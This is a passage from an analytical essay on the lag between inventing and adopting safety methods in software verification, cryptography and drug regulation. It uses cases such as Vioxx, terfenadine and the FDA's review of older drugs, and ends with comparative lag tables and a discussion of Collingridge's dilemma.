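The first row understates the adoption lag, because people had tested poisons on animals long before Fleming. For birth defects, the choice between 1954 and 1962 depends on whether one thinks a rat study would have been enough. The last row is the least certain. Doctors have always prescribed useless remedies, so 1937 marks only the arrival of the first widely effective drugs against bacteria. The method may also predate 1948. In 1898 the Danish physician Johannes Fibiger published a trial in which he gave diphtheria serum to patients admitted on alternate days. Counting that as the method gives a method lag of −39 years and an adoption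 lag of 64. But alternation still lets a doctor steer particular patients into one group or the other, so 1948 is the better date for a method that people had good reason to trust.

### Reviewing the drugs already approved

The 1962 amendments also applied to drugs that the FDA had let onto the market since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. In 1966 the agency asked the National Academy of Sciences to review them, and panels of specialists went through the published research and whatever the manufacturers could supply. By 1984 the FDA's count for 3,443 products stood at:

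- 2,225 effective;
- 1,051 not effective;
- 167 still undecided.

Thirty-one per cent of the products failed. A product could fail for lack of good evidence without being proven useless, and many were combinations or variants of the same ingredients. But their makers had had years to produce the evidence and a strong financial reason to do so.

One of the failures was Panalba, a popular combination of two antibiotics. Its maker, Upjohn, went to court and argued that the drug's long record of sales was evidence that it worked. A federal appeals court rejected the argument in 1970. Doctors had prescribed Panalba for more than a decade, but without a comparison group they could not tell whether the second antibiotic added any benefit.

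### Women left out of early trials

Doctors learn most from a trial about the kind of people who took part in it. From 1977 to 1993 the FDA kept most women who could become pregnant out of early trials, as Gaikwad describes. The rule was meant to protect unborn children, an understandable concern with thalidomide still a recent memory. But companies use early trials to work out how the body handles a drug and what dose to use, so for sixteen years they did much of that work on men.

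Women could take part in later trials, and many did. But in 1992 the US General Accounting Office reported that companies often failed to check whether men and women responded differently. The FDA reversed its policy the following year and asked companies to make that comparison.

The FDA approved the sleeping pill zolpidem in 1992 with the same recommended dose for both sexes. In 2013 the agency halved the dose for women, citing data that eight hours after taking 10 milligrams, about 15 per cent of women still had enough of the drug in their blood to impair their driving, compared with 3 per cent of men. The exclusion rule can't fully explain the failure, because nothing prevented anyone from correcting the dose during the twenty years after 1993. The tests had covered less than users assumed, as had the bank engineers' work to protect cash machines against codebreakers.

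The rule also produced little information about the danger that had prompted it. Companies still rarely enrol pregnant women in trials, so most evidence about how a new drug affects human pregnancy comes from women who take it after it goes on sale.

### The dispute over drug lag

Testing takes time, and some patients die waiting for a drug that would have saved them. In the early 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell compared Britain with the United States and found that useful drugs often reached British patients years earlier, a gap he called the "drug lag". Propranolol, the first widely used beta-blocker, went on sale in Britain in 1965, but the FDA approved it for angina only in 1973 and for high blood pressure only in 1976.

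The economist Sam Peltzman tried to add up the costs and benefits of the 1962 amendments in a 1973 paper. His argument had three steps:

1. An average of about 41 new drugs a year had reached the American market between 1951 and 1962, but only about 16 a year did so from 1963 to 1970. A model fitted to the earlier years predicted that the old rate would have continued, so he attributed the whole difference to the amendments.
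2. He estimated what the missing drugs would have been worth to patients from how much people bought of the new drugs that did appear.
3. He looked for a saving from fewer purchases of ineffective drugs, and found only a small one, because the share of new drugs that proved disappointing in use seemed hardly to have changed.

He concluded that the amendments left patients worse off by about as much as a 5 to 10 per cent tax on their drug spending.

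Critics replied that the number of new drugs had been falling since about 1959, three years before the amendments. The FDA added that most of the missing drugs were minor variations on existing ones, and that the number of important new drugs had fallen much less. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which had only a voluntary safety review in the 1960s. They found that new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about sixfold in the United States during that decade and about threefold in Britain. If whatever caused the British decline affected American companies equally, the amendments account for the remaining factor of two, which is a large effect but much smaller than the whole decline.

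Peltzman's second and third steps are weaker than the first because both rely on doctors and patients finding out fairly quickly which drugs work and buying accordingly. The review of older drugs suggests that doctors and patients often didn't, since about a thousand products without good evidence of benefit were still on sale years after their introduction. The same problem affects estimates of how many lives were lost because of a delay, since it takes a trial to show that the delayed drug saves lives at all.

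A delay can also spare patients harm. Britain approved another beta-blocker, practolol, in 1970, and had to restrict it within a few years because it damaged some patients' eyes and abdominal linings. The FDA never approved it. Neither practolol nor propranolol settles the argument, but regulators have an incentive to be too cautious. The victims of a bad drug can be identified, and they or their families can testify before Congress, as the parents of thalidomide children could, while hardly anyone knows who would have lived if a good drug had arrived two years earlier.

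Some of the delay came from a shortage of reviewers rather than from the standard of evidence. In 1992 the US Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and use the money to hire more reviewers. Over the next decade the typical review time fell from about two years to about one, and companies still had to prove that their drugs worked. This is strong evidence that approval can get faster without weaker testing, although a faster review does not shorten the years of trials that come before it.

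### Changes at the FDA in 2025 and 2026

The FDA has recently changed what safety evidence it asks for and how fast it reviews some drugs. In April 2025 it announced a plan to phase out animal testing for some drugs, starting with monoclonal antibodies, in favour of computer models and human tissue grown in the laboratory. Whether this weakens the evidence depends on how well the new methods predict harm in people. Animal tests can also mislead, as thalidomide showed. In June 2025 the agency introduced vouchers for drugs it considers national priorities, promising a decision within one or two months. In principle those drugs must meet the usual standard, but reviewers have much less time to find mistakes.

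The clearest reduction in testing requirements is in the evidence needed to show that a drug works. The FDA traditionally expected two successful trials. A 1997 law let it accept one trial with other supporting evidence, and it did so for more than a third of the drug uses it approved between 2005 and 2012. In February 2026 its commissioner, Marty Makary, and Vinay Prasad, who ran its centre for vaccines and other biological products, announced that one trial plus supporting evidence would become the default.

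The effect of this change depends on how strong the supporting evidence is. By the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of passing one trial by luck, and about a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two independent trials. If the supporting evidence were worthless, the new default would let through 40 times as many useless drugs from the same pool of candidates. The FDA could make up for this by tightening the threshold for the single trial to 1 in 1,600. That would give the same protection against luck, but unlike a second trial, it wouldn't guard against mistakes in how the first one was run.

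## Finding the harms of drugs already on sale

Companies design drug trials mainly to test whether a drug works. According to MDedge, a medical news service, most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. After approval, millions of people may take the drug, some for years. Harms that are rare or slow to develop will probably first appear in these patients, so someone has to notice them after the drug is on sale.

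### The rule of three

Suppose a drug causes a serious harm in one patient in 1,000, and nothing else causes that harm. The chance of no cases in a trial of *n* patients is 0.999ⁿ, which is 37 per cent for 1,000 patients and 5 per cent for 3,000.

Statisticians use the same calculation in reverse. If none of *n* patients suffers a particular harm, the 95 per cent upper limit on its risk is about 3/*n*, which is known as the *rule of three*. The rule comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, where *p* is the risk, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. So a trial with 3,000 patients and no cases can't rule out a harm to 1 in 1,000. If two million people then took the drug, 2,000 of them could suffer that harm.

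The limit is weaker for any smaller group within the trial. If 300 of the 3,000 patients were over 75, the trial can't rule out a harm to 1 in 100 people of that age. The rule also assumes that the investigators would have noticed a case. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* therefore advises readers of a trial that found no serious harms to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked and for how long.

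Harms that are also common illnesses are much harder to detect. Suppose 10 in 1,000 patients would have a heart attack anyway, and a drug raises that to 12. A trial would need about 85,000 patients for even an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase. If those 2 extra heart attacks per 1,000 were the only ones, 1,500 patients taking the drug would be enough for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

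### Yellow cards

In 1964, three years after doctors linked thalidomide to birth defects, Britain began asking doctors to report suspected drug reactions on yellow cards. The Yellow Card scheme now also accepts reports from patients, other health workers and drug companies. The regulator's staff look for unexpected patterns and compare them with trials and published research. Many other countries have similar systems of *spontaneous reporting*, in which people report suspected problems as they notice them.

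Spontaneous reporting works best when a harm is unusual and appears soon after someone takes the drug, because a few reports can then be convincing. In *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) searched regulators' records and the medical literature for drugs that companies or regulators had withdrawn between 1950 and 2014. For 71 per cent of them, the best evidence before the withdrawal was case reports or similarly weak studies.

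Most reactions go unreported, however. Doctors and patients in Britain are thought to report about 10 per cent of serious reactions and 2 to 4 per cent of the rest, according to *Awareness and compliance with pharmacovigilance requirements amongst UK oncology healthcare professionals*. Even toxic epidermal necrolysis, an often fatal reaction in which the skin comes away in sheets, can go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study that found 674 cases over six years, but the national reporting programme had received reports of only 4 per cent of them.

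The reports are also hard to interpret because they don't prove that the drug caused the harm or show how many people took it without trouble. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that regulators consider the number of reports such a poor guide to frequency that they tell companies to use the rule of three instead. That rule gives only an upper limit, so it can make a harm look more common than it is.

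Spontaneous reporting is least useful when a drug causes more of something that patients already suffer. In the 1980s doctors gave encainide and flecainide to people who had survived heart attacks, because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats that seemed to lead to sudden death. When one of these patients died suddenly, the doctor had no particular reason to suspect the drug. Researchers later compared the drugs with placebo and found that patients taking them died about three times as often as those given placebo (Pater, 2005, *Methodological considerations in the design of trials for safety assessment*).

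### Vioxx and the VIGOR trial

Rofecoxib, an arthritis painkiller that Merck began selling as Vioxx in 1999, had the same problem. Many people with arthritis are old enough to have heart attacks anyway. Rofecoxib relieved pain by blocking only the enzyme COX-2. Older anti-inflammatory painkillers also block a related enzyme, COX-1, and blocking COX-1 weakens the protection of the stomach lining and can cause bleeding ulcers.

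Merck ran a trial called VIGOR to show that this spared the stomach. About 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either rofecoxib or an older painkiller, naproxen. The rofecoxib group had fewer serious stomach problems but 20 heart attacks, compared with 4 in the naproxen group.

The paper that reported the trial in November 2000 included only 17 of the 20 heart attacks. The editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine* wrote in *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) that at least two of the paper's authors had known about the other three more than four months before publication. The omission also made the danger look more limited, because all three patients belonged to the large majority who had no medical need for aspirin. Without them, the count in that group was 9 heart attacks against 4 instead of 12 against 4. The FDA published the full figures in 2001.

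The paper presented the result as a benefit of naproxen, which makes blood less likely to clot. VIGOR had no placebo group, so its results couldn't show whether naproxen had prevented heart attacks or rofecoxib had caused them. But naproxen would have had to prevent four out of five heart attacks to explain the whole difference. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004) pooled 11 studies of patients outside trials and estimated that naproxen prevented about one in seven. If it had the same effect in VIGOR, rofecoxib would still have more than quadrupled the risk of a heart attack.

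### When the danger was already detectable

The same paper pooled 18 trials of rofecoxib in the order their results became available, to find when the risk was first detectable. In 2009 other researchers did the same with Merck's 30 placebo-controlled trials. Comparing rofecoxib with a placebo avoids the question about naproxen. A relative risk of 2 means people on rofecoxib had twice the risk of the comparison group.

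| Results available by | Comparison | Outcome | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2000 | Placebo or another painkiller | Heart attack | 2.30 (1.22–4.33) |
| End of 2000 | Placebo only | Death or a clot-related event | 2.18 (0.93–5.81) |
| June 2001 | Placebo only | Same | 1.35 (1.00–1.96) |
| April 2002 | Placebo only | Same | 1.39 (1.07–1.80) |
| September 2004 | Placebo only | Same | 1.43 (1.16–1.76) |

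*Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier. Merck rejected the 2009 analysis as flawed, and MDedge noted that all its authors had been consultants for people suing the company.

The table supports an earlier warning more clearly than an earlier withdrawal. A large share of the heart attacks counted in the first row came from VIGOR, so the dispute about naproxen affects that row too. In the placebo-controlled trials, chance remained a plausible explanation until mid-2001, and the harm was clear only by about April 2002. But patients could have taken other painkillers, and rofecoxib's main advantage was that it was easier on the stomach. When the alternatives are that good, a regulator doesn't need to be nearly certain of a harm before acting.

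Merck also had evidence that others couldn't see. In April 2001 its own analysis of two trials in people with Alzheimer's disease or memory problems found 34 deaths among 1,069 patients on rofecoxib and 12 among 1,078 on placebo. That July it sent the FDA figures of 29 and 17, which counted only deaths during treatment or soon after it.

In April 2002 the drug's label gained a warning about heart attacks and strokes (*Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*). Sales continued and reached $2.5 billion in 2003.

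### APPROVe and the withdrawal

The decisive evidence came from a trial called APPROVe, which Merck had set up to test whether rofecoxib prevented polyps in the bowel. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005), in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*, reported the results for the heart and circulation:

| | Rofecoxib | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
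| Patients | 1,287 | 1,299 |
| Patients with a clot-related event, such as a heart attack or stroke | 46 | 26 |
| Events per 100 patient-years | 1.50 | 0.78 |
| Deaths from any cause | 10 | 10 |

APPROVe's safety board recommended stopping the trial, and Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September 2004. The trial had been due to finish about two months later.

In APPROVe, the groups began to differ only after 18 months, three times as long as most pre-approval trials last. But in VIGOR, they differed within about a year. VIGOR's patients took twice the dose, which may explain the earlier difference. The 18-month delay in APPROVe may also be partly due to chance, since it is based on few events.

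### How many people it harmed

About 80 million people took rofecoxib. In the APPROVe trial, it caused roughly 16 extra heart attacks and strokes per 1,000 patients. At that rate, 80 million people would have had about 1.3 million extra heart attacks and strokes, a figure that appears in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026).

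This is probably much too high, because the patients in APPROVe took the drug for an average of 2.4 years, while many ordinary users took it for only weeks. If the average user took it for three months and the risk built up steadily, the same arithmetic gives about 130,000. On the other hand, ordinary users were less healthy than the people in the trials. *Using clinical trial data and linked administrative health data* found that 69 per cent of older arthritis patients in Western Australia were also taking medicines for heart or circulatory disease, while the design of the rofecoxib trials had excluded most such patients.

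A widely cited estimate for the United States alone is 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease. All these figures are uncertain, but even the lowest is hundreds of times the number of deaths from Elixir Sulfanilamide. Hardly any of the victims could know that the drug had caused their illness, because most of the heart attacks among its users would have happened anyway.

### Searching health records

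Moslemzadeh and colleagues tested how soon British medical records could have revealed the danger. They used the records of family doctors to find 3,218 rofecoxib users who had a first heart attack, stroke or diagnosis of heart failure. They then tried two methods:

- **Comparing patients.** They matched each case with up to four other users of the same age, sex and medical practice, and checked who was taking rofecoxib at the time. The link first became clear with three years of data.
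- **Comparing each patient with their own past.** They checked whether each patient was taking rofecoxib in the three months before the event, and did the same for earlier three-month periods. The link first became clear with two years of data. This method is called a *case-crossover* study, and it removes the effect of anything that stays the same about a person, such as their genes.

Moslemzadeh and colleagues conclude that the risk was detectable within two years, but the three-year figure is safer to rely on. As they acknowledge, a case-crossover study can make a drug look harmful while it is gaining popularity, because people are more likely to be taking it now than a year ago, whether or not it harms them. With two years of data, they estimated that rofecoxib almost quadrupled the risk, but with all five years the estimate fell to less than double. They also knew in advance which drug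 and which harm to look for.

By May 2002, three years after the British launch, VIGOR was two years old and the American label had changed a month earlier. So records wouldn't have given the first warning, but they could have helped to settle the argument over whether naproxen was protective. An analysis of the records of 1.4 million Californian patients, covering 1999 to 2001, found no protection from naproxen and a higher risk with rofecoxib than with its closest competitor, but it was published only after the withdrawal.

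### The 2007 law and Sentinel

In 2007 the US Congress responded with the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act. Previously the FDA had to negotiate with companies over new warnings and had little power to require studies of drugs already on sale. The act let the agency order both. It also required the FDA to build a system that could search the health records of 25 million people by July 2010 and 100 million by July 2012.

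The result was Sentinel, which began as a pilot in 2009 and became fully operational in 2016. Insurers and health systems keep their own records. When the FDA has a question, it sends each of them the same program, and they run it on their data and send back totals without names. Sentinel can therefore supply the number of people who took the drug and a comparison group, both of which spontaneous reports lack.

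Soon after dabigatran, a new drug to prevent blood clots, went on sale in 2010, the FDA received far more reports of serious bleeding for it than for warfarin, the standard treatment for decades. But a 2012 analysis of the pilot's data found that new users of dabigatran bled less often. Doctors rarely reported bleeding on warfarin because they already knew the drug caused it. A larger FDA study in 2014 found more bleeding in the stomach and bowel on dabigatran but less in the brain, which suggests that a quick search of records can get details wrong at first.

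The British records went back to 1987, and an epidemiologist published the case-crossover method in 1991, eight years before Vioxx went on sale. If routine use in the United States began when Sentinel became fully operational, adoption took 25 years. Dating the method from 1991 somewhat overstates how early it could be widely used, because few countries had suitable records then.

### Terfenadine and the heart's rhythm

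Some harms become easier to prevent once researchers understand their cause. Terfenadine, an allergy drug that didn't make people sleepy, went on sale in Europe in the early 1980s, and the FDA approved it in 1985 under the name Seldane. In autumn 1989, doctors at a naval hospital in Bethesda, Maryland, treated a patient with a fast, potentially fatal heart rhythm called *torsades de pointes*. *QTc prolongation assessment in anticancer drug development* describes this as the first recognised case linked to terfenadine. Doctors had known since 1966 that drugs could cause this rhythm, but they associated it mainly with heart drugs.

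Researchers worked out the cause over the next few years:

1. After each beat, heart cells reset themselves electrically by letting potassium flow out through channels in their walls. Terfenadine blocks the most important of these channels, now called hERG.
2. The heart then takes longer to reset. On a tracing of its electrical activity, this lengthens the *QT interval*, which is normally about 400 milliseconds. A long QT interval makes torsades more likely.
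3. Most patients were safe because the liver turned nearly all the terfenadine into another substance, fexofenadine, before it reached the heart. Fexofenadine relieves allergies without blocking the channel.
4. Some other medicines, including the antibiotic erythromycin, disable the liver enzyme that does this, and so does grapefruit juice. Terfenadine then builds up in the blood (*Beyond Body Weight*).

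According to Pater, heart specialists had examined tracings during terfenadine's development but missed the effect, reportedly because they measured them by eye or with callipers. Trials of terfenadine alone were also unlikely to reveal a danger that depended mostly on a second drug.

By the time terfenadine left the American market in 1998, its maker was selling fexofenadine instead. In May 2005, two international guidelines made testing for the effect a normal part of drug development. One covers laboratory and animal tests. Under the other, E14, companies give the new drug to healthy volunteers to show that it lengthens the QT interval by less than 10 milliseconds on average (*FDA's insights*). They also give some volunteers a drug known to lengthen the interval slightly, to show that the study can detect an effect that small. They usually include a dose of the new drug well above the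 normal one, to imitate what happens when the liver can't clear it.

Measuring the QT interval partly gets around the rule of three. If a drug kills one user in 50,000, a trial would need 150,000 patients to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one death. But a drug that blocks the channel tends to lengthen the QT interval in nearly everyone who takes enough of it, so a study of about a hundred volunteers can reveal the danger. This works only because researchers know how the harm happens and can measure an early step in it.

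*Advancing Torsades de pointes risk prediction* points out that a long QT interval doesn't always mean a high risk of torsades. The heart drug amiodarone, for example, lengthens the interval considerably but seldom causes torsades. Companies may therefore abandon some useful drugs unnecessarily.

The lags depend on what counts as the method. If it is the test for the drug's effect on the potassium current, which researchers published in 1993, the method lag was 8 years from the American approval in 1985, and the adoption lag was 12. If it is careful measurement of the QT interval, which doctors could do long before 1985, the method lag was negative and the adoption lag was more than 20 years. The earlier date is a little unfair, because until 1989 hardly anyone had reason to suspect that an allergy pill could disturb the heart.

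### How late the warnings come

Vioxx and terfenadine are famous, so they may not be typical. Onakpoya and colleagues calculated the median delays for all 462 withdrawn drugs:

| Interval | All drugs (median years) | Launched after 1960 (median years) |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first report of the harm | 8 | 4 |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 | 3 |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 | 10 |

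Vioxx was withdrawn five years after its launch, about half the median time for withdrawn drugs launched after 1960. Patients elsewhere also often remained exposed after one country withdrew a drug. Of the 462 withdrawn drugs, only 43 were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 were withdrawn in just one country. Some of this difference between countries may reflect reasonable disagreement, or drugs that were only ever sold in a few countries.

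Delays seem to have shortened over time, but part of the trend is an artefact. The search ended in 2014, so a drug launched in 2000 could appear in the data only if it was withdrawn within 14 years, whereas one launched in 1960 could appear if it was withdrawn within 54. The delay after the first report also overstates how slow regulators were. Onakpoya and colleagues looked for the earliest report of each harm already knowing that the drug had been withdrawn, while regulators at the time had that report among thousands of others, most of which did not lead to a confirmed harm.

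Withdrawals are only the worst outcomes. A 2017 study by Nicholas Downing and colleagues covered all 222 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, and followed them until February 2017. It found 3 withdrawals for safety reasons, 61 new boxed warnings (the strongest kind on an American label) and 59 public safety announcements by the FDA, according to Fricker's report for the news site ecancer. Within ten years of approval, 31 per cent of the products had at least one of these actions. The median time to the first was 4.2 years.

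Most of these drugs stayed on sale, and doctors could use them more safely after the new warnings, so a warning doesn't mean that approval was a mistake. Fast review wasn't a problem in itself, since products that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer safety events than others. Products it approved just before a deadline had more. Those with *accelerated approval*, which the FDA grants on early signs of benefit such as shrinking tumours, had about twice as many as products without it.

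*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, a study from January 2026, covered 52 cancer drugs approved this way between 2011 and 2020. The FDA later took some safety action on 36 of them (69 per cent), with a median delay of 2.2 years to the first action. The 69 per cent includes ordinary additions to the label, which Downing's 31 per cent does not. At most 12 of the 52 drugs (23 per cent) had a withdrawal, a boxed warning or a safety announcement.

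These drugs reached patients decades after the Yellow Card scheme began, and many after the 2007 law. Regulators still found some of the harms years late, which is hard to avoid for the rarest harms. If 100,000 people take a drug each year and it seriously harms 1 in 10,000 of them, there will be ten cases a year. If doctors report a tenth of those, the regulator will receive one report a year, and several years may pass before anyone sees a pattern. Sentinel can find the unreported cases, but somebody first has to suspect the drug, and ten cases a year may still be too few to distinguish from chance.

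## How long the lags were and what ended them

In the table, *W* is the year the capability came into wide use, *F* the year people recognised its main failure, *M* the year of the first method against that failure, and *R* the year the method became routine or required. Other dates would also be reasonable for most of the seven cases.

| Case | *W* | *F* | *M* | *R* | Method lag (years) | Adoption lag (years) | What got the method used |
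|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of large software | 1965 | 1949 | 2009 | not yet | 44 | 17 so far | cheaper proofs, still in progress |
| Proof of chip arithmetic | 1993 | 1994 | 1995 | 2003 | 2 | 8 | Intel's bill for the Pentium |
| Ciphers with long enough keys | 1977 | 1975 | 1977 | 1999 | 0 | 22 | a machine that searched for DES keys |
| Analysis of security protocols | 1995 | 1995 | 1996 | 2018 | 1 | 22 | repeated attacks on TLS |
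| Quantum-resistant cryptography | 2040, assumed | 1994 | 2024 | 2035, planned | −16 | 11 | government deadlines |
| Trials of whether drugs work | 1937 | 1898 | 1948 | 1962 | 11 | 14 | thalidomide, then a law |
| Record searches for harms of drugs on sale | 1999 | 2000 | 1991 | 2016 | −8 | 25 | Vioxx, then a law |

The chip lag is measured from 1993, when the Pentium went on sale, to 2003, when an Intel engineer said in a talk that proof was standard practice for arithmetic (Harrison, *Intel's Successes with Formal Methods*, 2003). Intel may have reached that point a few years earlier.

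In five of the seven cases, a method existed before the technology was in wide use or within two years afterwards. The median method lag is 1 year. The median adoption lag is between 17 and 22 years, depending on how long adoption in software takes to finish. This is close to Hoare's estimate that programming practice trailed research by twenty years. In most of these cases, people waited much longer for a method to come into use than for someone to invent it. Software is the clear exception, because proving large programs correct was so hard.

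### What produced the methods and what got them used

Six explanations for why a lag ended come up repeatedly. A case appears twice within the same row of this table if the same cause helped both to produce a method and to get it used.

| Possible cause | Helped produce the method | Helped get it used | No clear part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible disaster | none | chips, drug trials, drug monitoring | software, ciphers, protocols, quantum |
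| Cheaper tools | software, chips, protocols, drug monitoring | software, chips | ciphers, quantum, drug trials |
| Failures nobody could patch | none | chips, quantum | software, ciphers, protocols, drug trials, drug monitoring |
| Law and liability | none | ciphers, quantum, drug trials, drug monitoring | software, chips, protocols |
| Organised attack by outsiders | protocols, quantum | software, ciphers, protocols | chips, drug trials, drug monitoring |
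| Precise early warning | ciphers, quantum | quantum | software, chips, protocols, drug trials, drug monitoring |

Disasters did less to end the lag in software than one might expect. Hoare (2009), in *Retrospective*, recalled a general belief that fatal accidents, perhaps followed by an expensive lawsuit, would persuade software managers to consider proof, but this never happened. When a software error destroyed the European rocket Ariane 5 on its first flight in 1996, the managers initially responded by testing more. That was reasonable, because a test that ran the faulty code would have exposed the error.

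In medicine, disasters got stalled bills through the US Congress. The law that followed thalidomide required a kind of trial that had already existed for 14 years. A disaster can also lead to a new test if it reveals a harm nobody had known about. Thalidomide, for example, led to the rabbit tests for birth defects, although those are separate from the trials in the table.

Laws got methods used in four cases but didn't produce any of the methods. In the two drug cases, their effect is hard to separate from that of disasters, but the deadlines for quantum-resistant cryptography show that a government can act before anyone is hurt. Liability did little for software. According to Hoare, a company could always defend itself in court by showing that it had followed state-of-the-art practice. If every company relied on testing, none had a legal reason to be the first to use proof.

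Intel's division fault is the best example of a failure that nobody could patch. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) reports that the company's own tests had found the fault by May 1994, seven months before it offered to replace the chips. Finding the fault was not enough to make Intel treat it as urgent. The cost of the replacements is one reason that chipmakers turned to proof before software companies did. Harrison also pointed out that chip designs divide more neatly into parts and that computers can do more of the proving automatically.

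A company has a reason to check for irreversible failures before release only if it expects to suffer consequences from them. Elixir Sulfanilamide irreparably damaged patients' kidneys, yet its maker had not tested it for toxicity. Once a product is in use, the difficulty of changing it can even prolong the danger. Banks kept DES partly because they had already built it into their equipment.

Tools that reduce the work of proof matter most for software. Hoare roughly estimated that better computers and algorithms had together improved automatic proof a trillionfold between 1969 and 2009. The amount of human work has since fallen much further. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), Kaashoek and Zeldovich used AI agents to verify the kernel of xv6, a teaching operating system with 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. This took them 102 days and less than $3,000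 in AI subscriptions, plus the cost of some cloud computers. Verifying the similarly sized seL4 kernel took 20 person-years, though the two proofs don't establish the same things.

Changes to xv6 altered the compiled program and broke many of the proofs. The agents typically repaired them in 35 minutes, which largely removes the old objection that a proof of one version is no use for the next. The researchers still had to work out many of the main abstractions themselves. They also discovered late in the project that their crash-recovery theorem was empty, because it assumed every restart began with a fresh disk. The agents had recorded this in a long design document that the researchers hadn't read in full.

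According to *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), the work of writing proofs by hand was still keeping verified software out of everyday engineering in 2026. Effort explains much less of the lag in drug trials. Putting random allocations in sealed envelopes takes hardly more work than assigning every second patient to the treatment, but many researchers kept alternating patients for decades.

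Hoare thought hackers finally got the software industry interested in verification. Their attacks exploited errors that no reasonable set of tests would have found, and occasionally shut down commerce around the world at an estimated cost of $4 billion each time. In cryptography, most of the important attackers were researchers who published their results. Medicine has no real equivalent to these attackers, partly because outsiders have less information to work with. Not everyone who doubted Vioxx could see Merck's unpublished trial results, whereas anyone could study DES.

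Early warnings were common, but people seldom acted on them. Critics explained in 1975 that the DES key was too short, and the US government took 24 years to tell its agencies to use something stronger in new systems. Shor's warning about quantum computers had more effect, but people had decades to respond because the machines were hard to build.

Most of the methods came from researchers with good enough tools, often working on a precisely stated problem. The methods came into use when those who could adopt them began to suffer for not doing so, through a recall, a law or attacks on their systems. This conclusion is tentative because, with six possible causes and only seven cases, several other explanations would fit about as well.

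### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, argued that societies face a dilemma when they try to control a technology. Early on they can easily change it, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, change has become slow and expensive. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) repeats Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. Once the pollution was obvious, too much else depended on cars for change to be easy.

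Most of the seven cases fit only half of Collingridge's dilemma. In cryptography, people often foresaw the failure but still found it expensive to replace the system. Drugs fit the other half. Hardly anyone foresaw that thalidomide would cause birth defects, but once doctors had made the connection, it was fairly easy to stop selling the drug because few other products depended on it. The Pentium comes closest to fitting both halves. However, Collingridge was concerned mainly with social consequences, which are usually harder to predict than the time a computer needs to search for a key.

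*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) identifies three assumptions behind the dilemma, about time, knowledge and power. The assumption about power is especially doubtful for internet protocols, because the standards body could ban a weak cipher but couldn't make websites turn it off.

Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. Croy objected that this flexibility costs money, and that nobody can judge how much of it to buy without some idea of what might go wrong. He thought people usually have some idea. In 1990, for instance, they could predict the effects of an electric car much better than anyone in 1908 could predict the effects of cars. The hybrid trials of SIKE support both Collingridge and Croy. Engineers could not predict the attack that broke SIKE, but they knew that new schemes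 often fail, so they combined SIKE with an older scheme, which added little overhead.

Knowledge of this kind comes from experience with similar technologies. Genus and Stirling point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that Collingridge himself allowed that someone trying to avoid a big mistake may be able to learn from a class of similar decisions before much is known about the new technology.

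### Does progress make technology safer?

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, argues that safety is part of progress rather than an obstacle to it. Inventors created air brakes for trains and sprinklers for buildings to prevent deaths. He also argues that progress itself has become safer, because companies now test new products much more thoroughly before selling them. Drug companies, for example, did little or no testing a century ago and now run several stages of trials.

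One objection is that this is true only of the kinds of product that have already caused harm. Drug companies test new drugs carefully because earlier drugs poisoned people. Social media was a new kind of product, and companies released it without anything comparable to a drug trial. Crawford accepts that most past safety improvements came after accidents, and wants people to anticipate more of the risks.

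The history of drug regulation supports the objection, but aviation is a partial exception. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that industry leaders championed the US Air Commerce Act of 1926, which made some certification compulsory, because they believed aviation could not reach its commercial potential without federal safety standards. Planes had already been crashing for years, though, and the government tightened the standards considerably after later accidents, including one over the Grand Canyon in 1956.

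Quantum-resistant cryptography looks like a better exception, since the work began before anyone could build a quantum computer capable of breaking existing encryption. But cryptographers were already used to seeing systems fail, and NIST modelled its competition on the one it had organised after years of distrust over DES. The objection that careful testing usually follows earlier failures in the same class of product therefore seems right, although those failures don't have to injure anyone, and in cryptography a published attack was sometimes enough.

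### How far to trust an average

Choosing other reasonable dates changes the method lags greatly. One could count Ontario Hydro's small verified program as the first proof of serious software, the Danish diphtheria trial of 1898 as the first controlled trial, and IBM's secret knowledge of differential cryptanalysis as the method for ciphers, with the AES as its end point. The median method lag then falls to −3 years, and the median adoption lag rises to 25 years.

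One could also date the methods later, using the publication of differential cryptanalysis around 1990 for ciphers, the analysis of TLS 1.3 in 2016 for protocols, and the Sentinel pilot in 2009 for drug monitoring. With these dates, and with the lag for quantum-resistant cryptography measured from the start of secure websites in 1995, the median method lag rises to 13 years and the median adoption lag falls to 9.

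The mean is even less reliable. The method lags in the table average about 5 years, but about −2 without software. No plausible choice of dates makes any adoption lag negative, although the lag for protocols can be as short as two years.

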